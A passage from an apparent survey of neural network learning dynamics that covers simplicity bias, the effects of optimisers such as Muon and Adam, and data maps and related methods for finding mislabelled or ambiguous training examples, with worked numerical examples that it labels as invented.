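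*Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) also traces the preference for simplicity to the way an architecture turns weights into functions. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025), *Neural Redshift* found that the activation function and the weights of LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's values, can change the strength of this preference. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 version of CLIP with smoother activation functions, its sensitivity to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.33 on their scale, while its sensitivity to coarse structure stayed close to 3.3. They interpret this as a stronger simplicity bias, but the evidence is indirect, because a function that responds only to coarse structure in an image can still depend on that structure in a complicated way.

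### From a preference to an order

Guess-and-check draws complete sets of weights at random until one classifies every training example correctly. The architecture's preference for simple functions fully applies to this procedure, but there is no learning order because each failed network is discarded. An architecture's preference for simple functions therefore doesn't imply an order of learning.

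Explaining the order of learning requires a further assumption about training. One candidate is that at each stage the network resembles a random draw from the functions that fit the examples it has learned so far. Suppose function A has a complexity of 10 bits and is wrong on a quarter of all inputs, while function B has a complexity of 40 bits and is always right. Random weights give A with probability 2^(−10) and B with probability 2^(−40), and A fits m random examples with probability 0.75^m. A is then about 3.4 million times as likely as B after 20 examples, the two are about equally likely after 72, and B is about 2,900 times as likely as A after 100.

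If the number of examples a network has in effect learned grows during training, the network would pass from A to B. Mingard and colleagues tested a related claim by varying the size of the training set and examining each network when it first fitted the whole set, so their results don't show what the network computed earlier in training. The gradient-flow results do give an order in time, but that order depends on the strength of patterns in the data and the size of the starting weights, not on the number of weight settings that compute each function.

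### Learning without gradients

Guess-and-check can also test whether good generalisation needs gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used it alongside other optimisers that don't use gradients, and the resulting networks still generalised. They conclude that the tendency to find good solutions doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had earlier reported similar results for a larger network, VGG13. Eleven gradient methods and two non-gradient methods all produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model.

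*Neural Redshift* reports that the guess-and-check result holds with a different loss function but disappears with an architecture that Teney and colleagues call an "unbiased learner". Random search finds good networks only when the architecture makes them common.

The test is practical only on small problems, because the search quickly becomes too long as problems grow. Valle Pérez and colleagues computed generalisation bounds for a convolutional network that sorts 10,000 MNIST digits into two groups. Their bound implies that random weights would label all 10,000 digits correctly about once in 10^620 draws. Coin flips would do so about once in 10^3,010 tries, so the architecture makes a correct labelling far more likely, but the search is still infeasible.

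For larger networks, the evidence has to come from theory. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a standard test case in which the model represents a matrix as a product of other matrices. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the factors get wider, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, but that guess-and-check improves as the number of factors grows. Whether a network needs gradient descent to generalise may therefore depend on its width and depth.

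Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give perhaps the strongest theoretical argument for the architecture. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are a uniformly random choice from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the chance of an error on a new input is at most of the order of

wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about nine million weights. The bound is this small because the small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways. The weight settings that compute nearly the same function as the small network therefore take up far more volume than those that fit the training data but generalise badly.

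The bound still gets worse as W grows, which is at least compatible with the result on matrix factorisation. It is also weak for noisy labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the corresponding bound is of the order of Wε, so for a network 1,000 units wide it is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong. Madhow and Wang also measure only the finished network, so their theorem covers which solutions are common but not the order of learning.

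### Optimisers that change the order

Evidence about order also comes from optimisers that use gradients but process them differently. Muon, which has recently become popular because it trains quickly, rescales the gradient of each weight matrix so that all its directions have equal strength. In the earlier example of a two-layer linear network with modes of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent half learned the strong mode at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. In an idealised version of Muon, each layer's weight on each mode grows at speed 1 from near zero, so both modes have strength t² at time t. The weak mode is then half learned first, at 0.71, and the strong one at 1.41, because the weak mode has a lower strength to reach.

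Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified Muon in deep linear networks and linear attention. They found that it is faster because it avoids the saddle points, and so loses the gradual growth in complexity seen in gradient descent. In their experiments, Muon struggled to find structure shared by several tasks, and it may also be more prone to fitting spurious features.

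However, *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that noise from small batches restores the sequence. A rough calculation shows why. In the example, Muon reduces each mode's gradient to its sign. If the gradients are 4 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the sign is right on about 66 per cent of steps for the strong mode and 54 per cent for the weak one. Since wrong steps cancel right ones, the average speeds are 0.31 and 0.08, close to the original ratio of 4 to 1. With very little noise, both signs are nearly always right and both modes move at the same speed. The order of learning therefore depends on the batch size as well as the update rule.

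Adam, long the default optimiser for deep networks, also weakens the bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares it with gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks trained to separate clusters of points. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible and classified test points more accurately. Adam also did better on datasets with spurious cues, where Muon seems to do worse. A weaker simplicity bias can help or hurt, depending on whether the simple features are the reliable ones.

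These results show that the optimiser can change which functions a network learns first and which it ends up with. They provide less evidence about which images it learns first. Hacohen and colleagues found that networks learned real data in much the same order when they changed the optimiser, though their experiments predate Muon. A direct test would be to train one group of networks with Muon and another with SGD on CIFAR-10, then compare each image's accessibility scores between the two groups.

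### Simple or merely frequent?

The shared order in which networks learn examples largely vanished on some of the synthetic data that Hacohen and colleagues tried, so the data must contribute to it. The relevant property may be how often patterns occur, as *Position* suggests, if the frequent patterns in natural data are also simple.

Gradient descent favours frequent patterns. In a linear model, if one cue appears in twice as many examples as another and is equally reliable, it contributes twice as much to the correlation between inputs and labels, so the initial gradient towards it is twice as strong. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because networks with random weights favour simple functions before they have seen any data. Frequency also doesn't explain why gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to find a parity rule, which holds for every example in its dataset.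 Counting only patterns that involve a few inputs at a time would exclude parity, but it would also build simplicity into the definition of a pattern.

It can also be unclear which explanation a case supports. *Position* describes OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. During training, OpenFold seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions resemble the best lower-dimensional projections of its final ones. It first learns the directions in which a protein extends furthest, which resembles the bias towards principal components. We don't yet know whether any existing theory would have predicted this.

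### What a rule costs in bits

We can make the compression account of Marty and colleagues concrete by counting bits. For N examples, the total length of a rule and the label information it leaves out is

L(rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

The first term is fixed, and the second grows with the dataset. In an invented example, a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and gives the right label 89 per cent of the time, which leaves about 0.5 bits per label. A rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits but leaves only 0.1 bits per label, and a rule that also uses a complicated background cue takes 20,000 bits and leaves 0.02.

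| Examples | Shortcut | Shape | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,100 | 20,020 |
| 4,500 | 2,450 | 2,450 | 20,090 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 3,000 | 20,200 |
| 225,000 | 112,700 | 24,500 | 24,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,200 | 102,000 | 40,000 |

The shape rule takes 1,800 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it reduces the total number of bits after 4,500 examples. Beyond 225,000 examples, using the background cue also reduces the total. If that cue is unreliable in new surroundings, the extra data have made the classifier worse there.

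Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Networks had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and each picture also contained a colour and a small watermark that helped predict the label. They estimated the description length of each feature, predicted the dataset size at which networks should switch from one feature to another, and then trained networks on datasets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal compressor switches all at once.

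The close agreement doesn't identify the source of the bias. To estimate a feature's complexity, the experimenters trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the networks had learned it. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. The theory can therefore predict which of several competing features a network will learn to rely on, but it can't explain why colour is simpler than shape for a network.

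The test doesn't rule out pattern frequency as an explanation either. Each watermark came from a bank of random patterns. Larger banks delayed the switch to watermarks, as the theory predicts, but they also made each pattern rarer in a dataset of the same size.

Dataset size isn't training time, so the compression account also needs an extra premise before it implies an order of learning. Its trade-off has the same form as the one between functions A and B. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of each function's weight gives 10 + 0.415m bits for A and 40 bits for B.

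### People learn the simple rule first too

If other kinds of learner also learn simple rules before complex ones, the details of neural networks can't be essential to that order. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature was right for most of the bees but not all. Both people and small neural networks learned the bees that fitted such a rule faster than the others. The experimenters also inferred the rule each person was using at each point and counted how often changing a single feature would change the rule's answer. This count rose during learning in both people and networks.

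*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 207 people and eight kinds of bug. Six kinds followed a one-feature rule and two were exceptions. When the bugs came in random order, people's accuracy on the exceptions was 44 per cent in the first of five blocks. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so some people were evidently applying the rule to the exceptions too. By the third block, 48 per cent of them were following the rule alone and 25 per cent had also learned the exceptions. Networks trained on the same sequences of bugs showed the same early dip. The experimenters had tuned the networks' learning rate and noise to match human accuracy, though, so the close fit between the curves is weaker evidence that people and networks learn alike than the dip is.

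People presumably don't learn by gradient descent in a layer of ReLU units, so neither is needed to learn a simple rule first. But people and networks may do so for different reasons. The one-feature rule was right for 75 per cent of the bugs, so even a learner with no bias towards simplicity might start with it because it works so often.

Another experiment in the 2026 study comes closer to separating the two explanations. Before the main task, 1,027 people practised on other bugs. Some learned a one-feature rule, while others learned a rule that combined two features, neither of which was useful alone. Both rules were right for every bug, but people were less accurate with the combined rule and improved more slowly. Networks' accuracy in the first block averaged 64 per cent with the one-feature rule and 53 per cent with the combined one. The number of examples a rule covers therefore doesn't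 alone determine how fast people or networks learn it. But a learner that only tracked how often each single feature appears with each label would also find the combined rule harder, so the frequency of simple cues could still explain the result.

The practice also affected the main task. People who had practised the one-feature rule showed a larger gap between rule-following bugs and exceptions than people who had practised the combined rule. Among networks that then saw the bugs in random order, accuracy on the exceptions late in training was 71 per cent after one-feature practice and 74 per cent after combined practice. Both groups had comparable data in the main task, so the strength of the bias depended partly on what the learner had already learned.

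## How is a data map built, and what did the first ones show?

A record of the order in which a model learns examples can help people check a dataset that is too large to read. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) turned such records into data maps. A data map plots every example in a training set, and the position of each depends on how much probability the model gave the example's recorded label during training. The first maps were of text datasets. To map each dataset, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on it. This language model has 355 million weights and had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text.

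### From a training run to a map

To build a map, one fine-tunes the model on the full training set for E epochs. After each epoch e, one notes pₑ, the probability that the model gives to the example's recorded label. Three numbers then summarise each example:

confidence: m = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

variability: s = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − m)²]

correctness: c = (number of epochs in which the model predicts the recorded label) / E

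Confidence is the mean of the recorded probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. The plot shows variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Each point's colour shows its correctness, which can take only E + 1 values.

Here are four invented examples from a task with two classes, so that a prediction is correct when the probability is above 0.5:

| Example | Probability of recorded label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
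|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.6 |

A lies at the top left of the map, in the region that Swayamdipta and colleagues call easy-to-learn (high confidence, low variability). B lies at the bottom left, in the hard-to-learn region (low confidence, low variability). C and D lie to the right, in the ambiguous region (high variability).

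C and D have similar positions on the map but little else in common. The model forgets C twice and is wrong on it again at the end. It learns D in the third epoch and never forgets it. Although the model just learns D late, D has higher variability than C and so ranks as more ambiguous.

The formulas don't use the order of the epochs, so they cannot separate these cases. If D's probabilities ran backwards, from 0.95 down to 0.05, the model would have learned the example early and then lost it, but D's point on the map would be the same. A data map therefore keeps less information about the learning order than the dates of learning do. Confidence keeps some of it, because an example can have a high average probability only if the model learned it early. In this respect, confidence is similar to the accessibility score of Hacohen and colleagues, but it is computed from a single run and uses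 probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

The model also trains on the same examples whose probabilities go into the map, so from the second epoch on, a high probability may partly reflect memorisation. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023), in *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, avoid this by training several copies of the model for one epoch each, with new seeds, and taking the mean and standard deviation over the copies. Their variability therefore measures how much separate short runs disagree, rather than how much one run changes between epochs. D has the highest variability of the four examples above, but if the model always learned it only in the third epoch, its variability on their measure would be low, because every run would end before learning it.

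### Why the points form a bell

The points on a typical map form a bell lying on its side, with one arm along the top, another along the bottom and a bulge to the right. Part of this shape is pure arithmetic. A probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p, and the average of the squared probabilities is never larger than m. The variance equals that average minus m², so

s² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

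and variability cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)). This limit is zero when confidence is 0 or 1, and it reaches its highest value, 0.5, when confidence is 0.5. With equal scales on the two axes it is a half circle. The limit is 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for C and D. An example reaches it only if its probability is exactly 0 or 1 at every epoch.

The outer edge of the bell would thus look the same for any dataset and any model, but the positions of the points inside it can differ. It is mathematically possible for an example to have a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of zero, but real maps often have few points there, which is why *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) describes the shape as an inverted C. That region is probably sparse because a network fine-tuned for several epochs seldom leaves an example at a middling probability throughout.

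When it does, the map can mislead. Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, split the uncertainty about an example into two parts:

m(1 − m) = s² + (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(1 − pₑ)

The first part is the square of variability. The second is large when the individual probabilities are close to 0.5. If a model gives an example a probability of 0.5 at every epoch, the second part reaches its maximum, 0.25, but variability is zero, so a data map does not count the example as ambiguous. Seedat and colleagues work with medical tables, in which patients with similar records can have different outcomes, and a model's probabilities for such patients may well stay near 0.5 throughout training.

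They define ambiguity by the second part instead, which is 0.17 for C and 0.10 for D. This reverses the order that variability gives and fits the ordinary meaning of "ambiguous" better. Computing it requires no further training, because it equals m(1 − m) minus the squared variability, and the map already supplies m and the variability.

The bell shape can also disappear when the task changes. Lago and colleagues mapped a dataset of Twitter posts that may each express several emotions. They defined a post's probability at each epoch as the average of the model's probabilities for its recorded emotions, so the average hardly changes if the model becomes surer of "anger" and less sure of "disgust". Variability was low almost everywhere on these maps, which they attribute to the averaging.

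### The first maps and the ambiguous third

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four datasets. SNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI has the same task with sentences from ten genres. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In WinoGrande, the smallest of the four with about 40,000 training examples, the model chooses which of two candidates fills a blank, as in "Anna lent Ruth an umbrella because ___ had forgotten hers."

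The easy-to-learn region held the most examples. This matches earlier findings on pictures by Hacohen and colleagues and Toneva and colleagues, whose networks learned many examples early and never forgot them. To test whether a model needs all those easy examples, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large again from its original weights, using only a third of the data, chosen from one part of the map. They tested it in-distribution, on examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution, on examples that other people had collected independently. For WinoGrande, the out-of-distribution test was the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar puzzles written by experts.

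| Training data | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of WinoGrande | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

When trained on the most ambiguous third of the data, the model scored only one point lower in-distribution than when trained on the full dataset, and it scored higher out-of-distribution. When trained on a random third, it scored more than six points lower in-distribution. The other three datasets broadly showed the same small loss in-distribution and gain out-of-distribution from training on the most ambiguous third.

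The in-distribution comparison with a random third of the data is the more convincing part of the WinoGrande result. The out-of-distribution test has only 424 items, so the 1.6-point gain over the full dataset is about seven puzzles. Scores on that test also depend only weakly on the training data, since discarding two thirds of the examples at random lowered the score by just 0.4 points. The best evidence that ambiguous examples help on unfamiliar data is that the pattern repeats across datasets.

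When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the ambiguous subset to 17 per cent or less of WinoGrande, training failed. It worked again when they replaced a tenth of the subset with easy-to-learn examples, which at 17 per cent means about 700 of nearly 6,900 examples. They conclude that easy examples matter for optimisation, though a model needs few of them.

Chatterjee's account of gradients may explain this. In his account, easy examples are those whose gradients largely agree, so even a few hundred may push the weights in a consistent direction at the start of training, while the gradients of ambiguous examples partly cancel. This explanation is a guess, because nobody measured gradients in this experiment.

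Later attempts with newer models have supported the recipe only in part. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz applied it to DeBERTa-large, a successor to RoBERTa, on six datasets. Compared with training on all the data, training on the ambiguous third raised accuracy on six of eight out-of-distribution tests, left one unchanged and lowered one by 3.4 points. The average gain was 0.6 points. In-distribution accuracy fell on five of the six datasets, including a loss of 3.3 points on WinoGrande, compared with one point in the original experiment.

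On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 87.0 to 63.8 per cent, close to what a model would get by always answering "yes". BoolQ has fewer than 10,000 training questions, so a third of it is smaller than the WinoGrande subsets on which training began to fail. The number of examples kept may therefore matter as much as the percentage.

Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*, used DeBERTaV3-large, a later version of DeBERTa, both to map MultiNLI and to train on its ambiguous third. They tested it on AdversarialNLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote over three rounds to fool existing models. Accuracy on the three rounds was 59.0, 46.1 and 41.9 per cent, against 59.9, 45.1 and 42.1 for training on the full dataset, so there was no clear gain. They had tuned the training settings for the full dataset, which put the smaller one at a disadvantage.

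### Wrong labels and disagreeing annotators

Wrong labels should show up in the hard-to-learn region. If a sentence pair is labelled "follows" but the model learns from most of the data that it is a contradiction, the model will give the recorded label a low probability until it memorises the pair. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1 per cent of the labels in a training set (about 400 examples for WinoGrande) and trained RoBERTa-large on the result. They then fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the flipped examples from untouched ones by their confidence alone. With a single input, such a classifier simply marks every example below a certain confidence as suspect.

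They applied this cut-off to the original data, which had no artificial errors, and inspected samples of the flagged and unflagged examples.

| Dataset | Flagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous (%) | Unflagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67 | 13 |
| SNLI | 76 | 4 |

Low-confidence examples evidently have problems far more often than randomly chosen ones. But the figures combine wrong labels with sentences that have no clear answer, so the share of actual errors must be lower, by an unknown amount. The WinoGrande figure is also based on very few cases. The paper describes samples of 50, but the cut-off flagged only 31 WinoGrande examples, so 67 per cent would be about 21 examples.

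If 13 per cent of the unflagged WinoGrande examples really are mislabelled or ambiguous, as the right-hand column suggests, the training set contains more than 5,000 such examples, and the cut-off found about 21. Even if the true rate were only 3 per cent, it would have missed over 1,000. Reviewing the flagged examples would waste little time, but it would leave the dataset hardly cleaner. A higher cut-off would catch more of the problems but also flag more sound examples.

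Some examples have low confidence because people don't agree on the answer either. Several annotators independently labelled each sentence pair in part of SNLI, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found that pairs on which the annotators agreed tended to have higher confidence. Confidence thus partly reflects how clear an example is to people, not only the behaviour of RoBERTa-large. Low confidence may mean that the label is wrong or that reasonable readers would judge the pair differently, and the example's position on the map does not show which.

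### Regions without borders

The points spread continuously along the bell, with no clear boundaries between the three regions. People therefore choose a fraction q, often a third. They label the fraction q of examples with the highest variability "ambiguous" and the fraction q with the lowest confidence "hard-to-learn". As Du and colleagues point out, an example can then be both.

This overlap is very large. Du and colleagues report that, with RoBERTa-large and q at 33 per cent, 64.2 per cent of MultiNLI examples are in neither group, so the two groups together cover 35.8 per cent. If they didn't overlap, they would cover 66 per cent. They therefore share 30.2 per cent of the dataset, which is 92 per cent of each group.

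The two rankings probably overlap because of the map's shape. Most examples sit near the top left, and along the upper arm leading away from them, confidence falls as variability rises. The rankings disagree mainly about the relatively few examples on the lower arm. With a stricter q of 10 per cent, the overlap falls to 57 per cent.

So an experiment comparing the "ambiguous" and "hard-to-learn" thirds may be comparing two nearly identical training sets. Swayamdipta and colleagues got better results with the ambiguous third, but if their MultiNLI map resembled this one, the two sets differed in fewer than a tenth of their examples, and only those could explain the better results. Both thirds may help mainly because they leave out the easiest examples.

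### How much a map depends on the model

Every map depends on the model whose training produced it. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the positions were reasonably stable when only the seed changed, with correlations of 0.75 or higher between runs. These correlations are higher than those Daga and Ramu found for forgetting in image networks, but consistency is easier to achieve with fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-large, because they all start from the same pretrained weights and the seed affects only the final layer and the order of the data.

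A correlation of 0.75 still leaves the scores of many examples uncertain. If the scores followed a normal distribution, two runs with that correlation would share about 69 per cent of their top third, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Averaging several runs is therefore better when using a map to judge a single example rather than a large group.

There is less evidence from other models. In an appendix, Swayamdipta and colleagues also drew maps with BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, with two older kinds of text network, and with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. But they ran the selection and label-noise experiments only with RoBERTa. Selecting examples with a map roughly doubles the computation, because a full training run has to finish first. Maps from runs that stopped early looked similar, so a shorter first run might be enough.

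Du and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed by drawing the map with one model and training another on the most ambiguous third of the examples. In the results below, the second model is always DeBERTaV3-large. With ordinary training on all of MultiNLI, it scored 59.9 per cent on the first round of AdversarialNLI. The overlap column uses the same calculation as before.

| Model that drew the map | Its own accuracy on MultiNLI (%) | Overlap of ambiguous and hard-to-learn thirds (%) | Accuracy of DeBERTaV3-large on AdversarialNLI, round 1 (%) |
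|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 67.3 | 13 | 42.5 |
| ELECTRA-small | 82.1 | 41 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-small | 87.8 | 84 | 60.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.3 | 88 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9 | 92 | 61.0 |

A small model can produce a useful map. Fine-tuning DeBERTaV3-small takes about a seventh of the computation that DeBERTaV3-large needs, and its map worked just as well. The sets of ambiguous examples overlapped nearly as much between models of different sizes as between models of one size trained with different seeds. A better model does not always produce a better map. BERT-large is less accurate than DeBERTaV3-small, but its map gave the best result.

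The maps of the two weakest models, however, did real harm. Du and colleagues attribute this to what each model is still learning in the later epochs. A capable model has learned the simple examples by the end of the first epoch, so their probabilities stay high and steady while those of the difficult examples climb. A weak model spends the whole run learning the simple examples, so their probabilities climb and have high variability, while those of the difficult examples stay low. The examples that TinyBERT's map labels "ambiguous" are therefore largely ones that RoBERTa-large's map labels "easy". The second model's in-distribution accuracy stayed high, at 89.3 per cent with TinyBERT's map, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

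These results connect the regions of the map to the order of learning. Models may learn the examples in much the same order, but a training run covers only part of that order, and the examples with high variability are the ones the model was learning in that part. A longer run or a stronger model shifts that part towards harder examples.

When a language model writes the training examples, the data map also depends on that model. Lago and colleagues had several open models, including versions of Gemma and Llama, write examples for four tasks, and compared the resulting maps with those of human-written data. For sentiment and part-of-speech tagging, the maps of text from the largest Gemma model looked much like the human ones. Its maps for emotions contained no hard-to-learn examples, and its maps for grammatical structure contained no easy ones, probably because the generated analyses were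 often faulty.

When Lago and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with other models, the positions stayed fairly stable overall, but the synthetic sentiment examples shifted in a more lopsided way than the human-written ones, as though some suited one architecture and some another. They also showed the generating models examples from each region and explicitly asked for ambiguous ones, but this had no consistent effect on where the new examples landed.

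## Can learning dynamics tell mislabelled examples from rare or ambiguous ones?

A network may learn a picture late because the label is wrong, because the picture shows something rare, or because people disagree about what it shows. For example, a dataset might contain an ordinary frog labelled "ship", a correctly labelled frog of a bright blue species, and a brown blur that some people call a frog and others a bird. All three may fall in the hard-to-learn region of a data map, even though somebody cleaning the dataset should correct the first label, keep the second picture and perhaps record both answers for the third.

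Seedat and colleagues' split of uncertainty can identify the blurred picture if the probability of its recorded label stays near one half throughout training. But the method uses only that probability, which may be low for most of training for both frogs. Telling the frogs apart takes more information, such as which label the network predicts instead, or how it classifies each picture when that picture is left out of training.

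### Counting forgetting events

Toneva and colleagues count forgetting events by comparing the network's prediction each time an example appears in a batch with its prediction the previous time. When they rank examples, they treat any that the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often.

In a test of whether wrong labels lead to forgetting, 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures were given random labels. The most forgotten pictures were mislabelled ones, and no mislabelled picture was unforgettable. An unforgettable picture therefore very probably has the right label. But being forgotten doesn't show that a label is wrong, since fewer than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures were unforgettable even with their original labels.

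Forgetting also increases for reasons unrelated to labels. When Toneva and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every MNIST digit in the same way, the share of unforgettable examples fell from 91.7 to 75.3 per cent, although every digit kept its label and no kind of digit became rarer. Adding heavy pixel noise to a fifth of CIFAR-10 produced much the same distribution of forgetting events as random labels did.

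In later tests, forgetting counts were poor even at finding random wrong labels. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues measured this by the AUC, the chance that a mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Forgetting counts scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 the mislabelled pictures tended to have fewer forgetting events than the others. This is probably because a network often learns a wrong label so late that it has little time left to forget it. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and Maini and colleagues for at most 100, which may explain part of the disagreement.

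### Leaving the example out

The consistency score measures how well the rest of the data supports an example's label. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, define it as

C(x, y) = average over n of P(a network trained on n other examples predicts y for x)

Estimating every term separately for CIFAR-10 would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues made the estimation feasible by testing each network on all the pictures it had not trained on. They also used only some subset sizes, from 10 to 90 per cent of the data, and trained 2,000 networks for each.

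The pictures with the lowest scores included apparent label errors, ambiguous pictures and correct but odd ones, such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle. The single score mixes cases that a person cleaning the data wants to separate. The probabilities behind the average may distinguish them better. Suppose the blue frog has one relative in the dataset, and training on that relative is enough for a network to recognise it. A random subset with a share s of the data contains the relative with probability s, so the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the subset grows. For the frog labelled "ship", more data makes the network more likely to answer "frog", so the chance that it answers "ship" stays low or falls. But if the blue frog has no relatives, its chance of a correct answer may stay low too.

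The confidence measure from a data map can substitute for the consistency score and takes much less compute, because it needs only one training run. Its rank correlation with the score was about 0.9 at best. This is surprising, because confidence describes examples used in training, while the consistency score describes examples held out of it. Distances between raw pixels hardly correlated with the score.

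Jiang and colleagues removed pictures from the bottom of this ranking on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy improved at first, then got worse after about 10,000 removals. They explain that the mislabelled pictures were mostly at the very bottom, with rare but correctly labelled pictures above them. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-scoring pictures was no better than removing random ones.

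### The zig-zag path

A data map tracks only the probability of the recorded label. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, tracked the probabilities of all the classes. For an easy example, the prediction moved straight to the recorded label. For a hard one, it often followed a zig-zag path, moving first towards the answer that similar examples suggest and then towards the recorded label.

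They explain the turn by the effect of one example on another. When SGD takes a small step on example u, the predicted probabilities q for another example o change by approximately

η · A(o) · K(o, u) · (label of u − q(u))

Here η is the learning rate, and K(o, u) measures how similarly the network treats the two examples at that moment. The bracketed term is the difference between u's label and the network's prediction for u, and A(o) converts the result into a change in probabilities.

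Suppose the frog labelled "ship" has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.2 to each of 20 ordinary frogs. With ten classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so each gap is about 0.9. Leaving A aside, the ordinary frogs push the prediction towards "frog" with a strength of 20 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 3.6 per epoch, while the mislabelled frog's own label pushes it towards "ship" with a strength of 0.9. Once the network gives the ordinary frogs' labels a probability of 0.99, their combined push is only 0.04, but the mislabelled frog's own gap is close to 1, so the prediction turns towards "ship".

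The middle of the path can therefore separate examples that look alike on a data map. These probabilities are invented:

| Picture | Recorded label | Midway: frog, ship, bird | At the end: frog, ship, bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog | ship | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 |
| Blue frog | frog | 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Brown blur | frog | 0.50, 0.02, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.01, 0.05 |

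Midway through training, the network strongly favours one answer other than the given label for the mislabelled frog, has no clear favourite for the blue frog, and splits its probability between two plausible answers for the blurred image. This method would fail to separate the rare example from a mislabelled one if the blue frog resembled a common blue bird, because the network's predictions over training would then look like those for a bird mislabelled as a frog.

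On real pictures the path is so noisy that the zig-zag appears only after smoothing. Ren and colleagues smoothed it by keeping a moving average of the predictions for each example, with a weight of 95 per cent on the old average and 5 per cent on the new prediction. They then changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. At the best point for stopping early, the network's top answer was the original label for about 70 per cent of those 1,000. With smoothing, the figure was over 80 per cent. By the end of training it was zero, because the network had memorised all the wrong labels.

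A person could flag every example whose smoothed prediction disagrees with its label and use the prediction as a suggested correction. But the 80 per cent figure counts only the wrong labels that the method recovers, not the correct labels it would overturn, which would probably include many on rare pictures. The method also depends on similar examples having mostly correct labels. When Ren and colleagues trained new networks on the smoothed predictions, the benefit shrank at very high noise levels.

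The explanation extends beyond images. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) also plots learning paths for a network that classifies news articles and applies the same decomposition to the fine-tuning of language models.

### A deliberately false class

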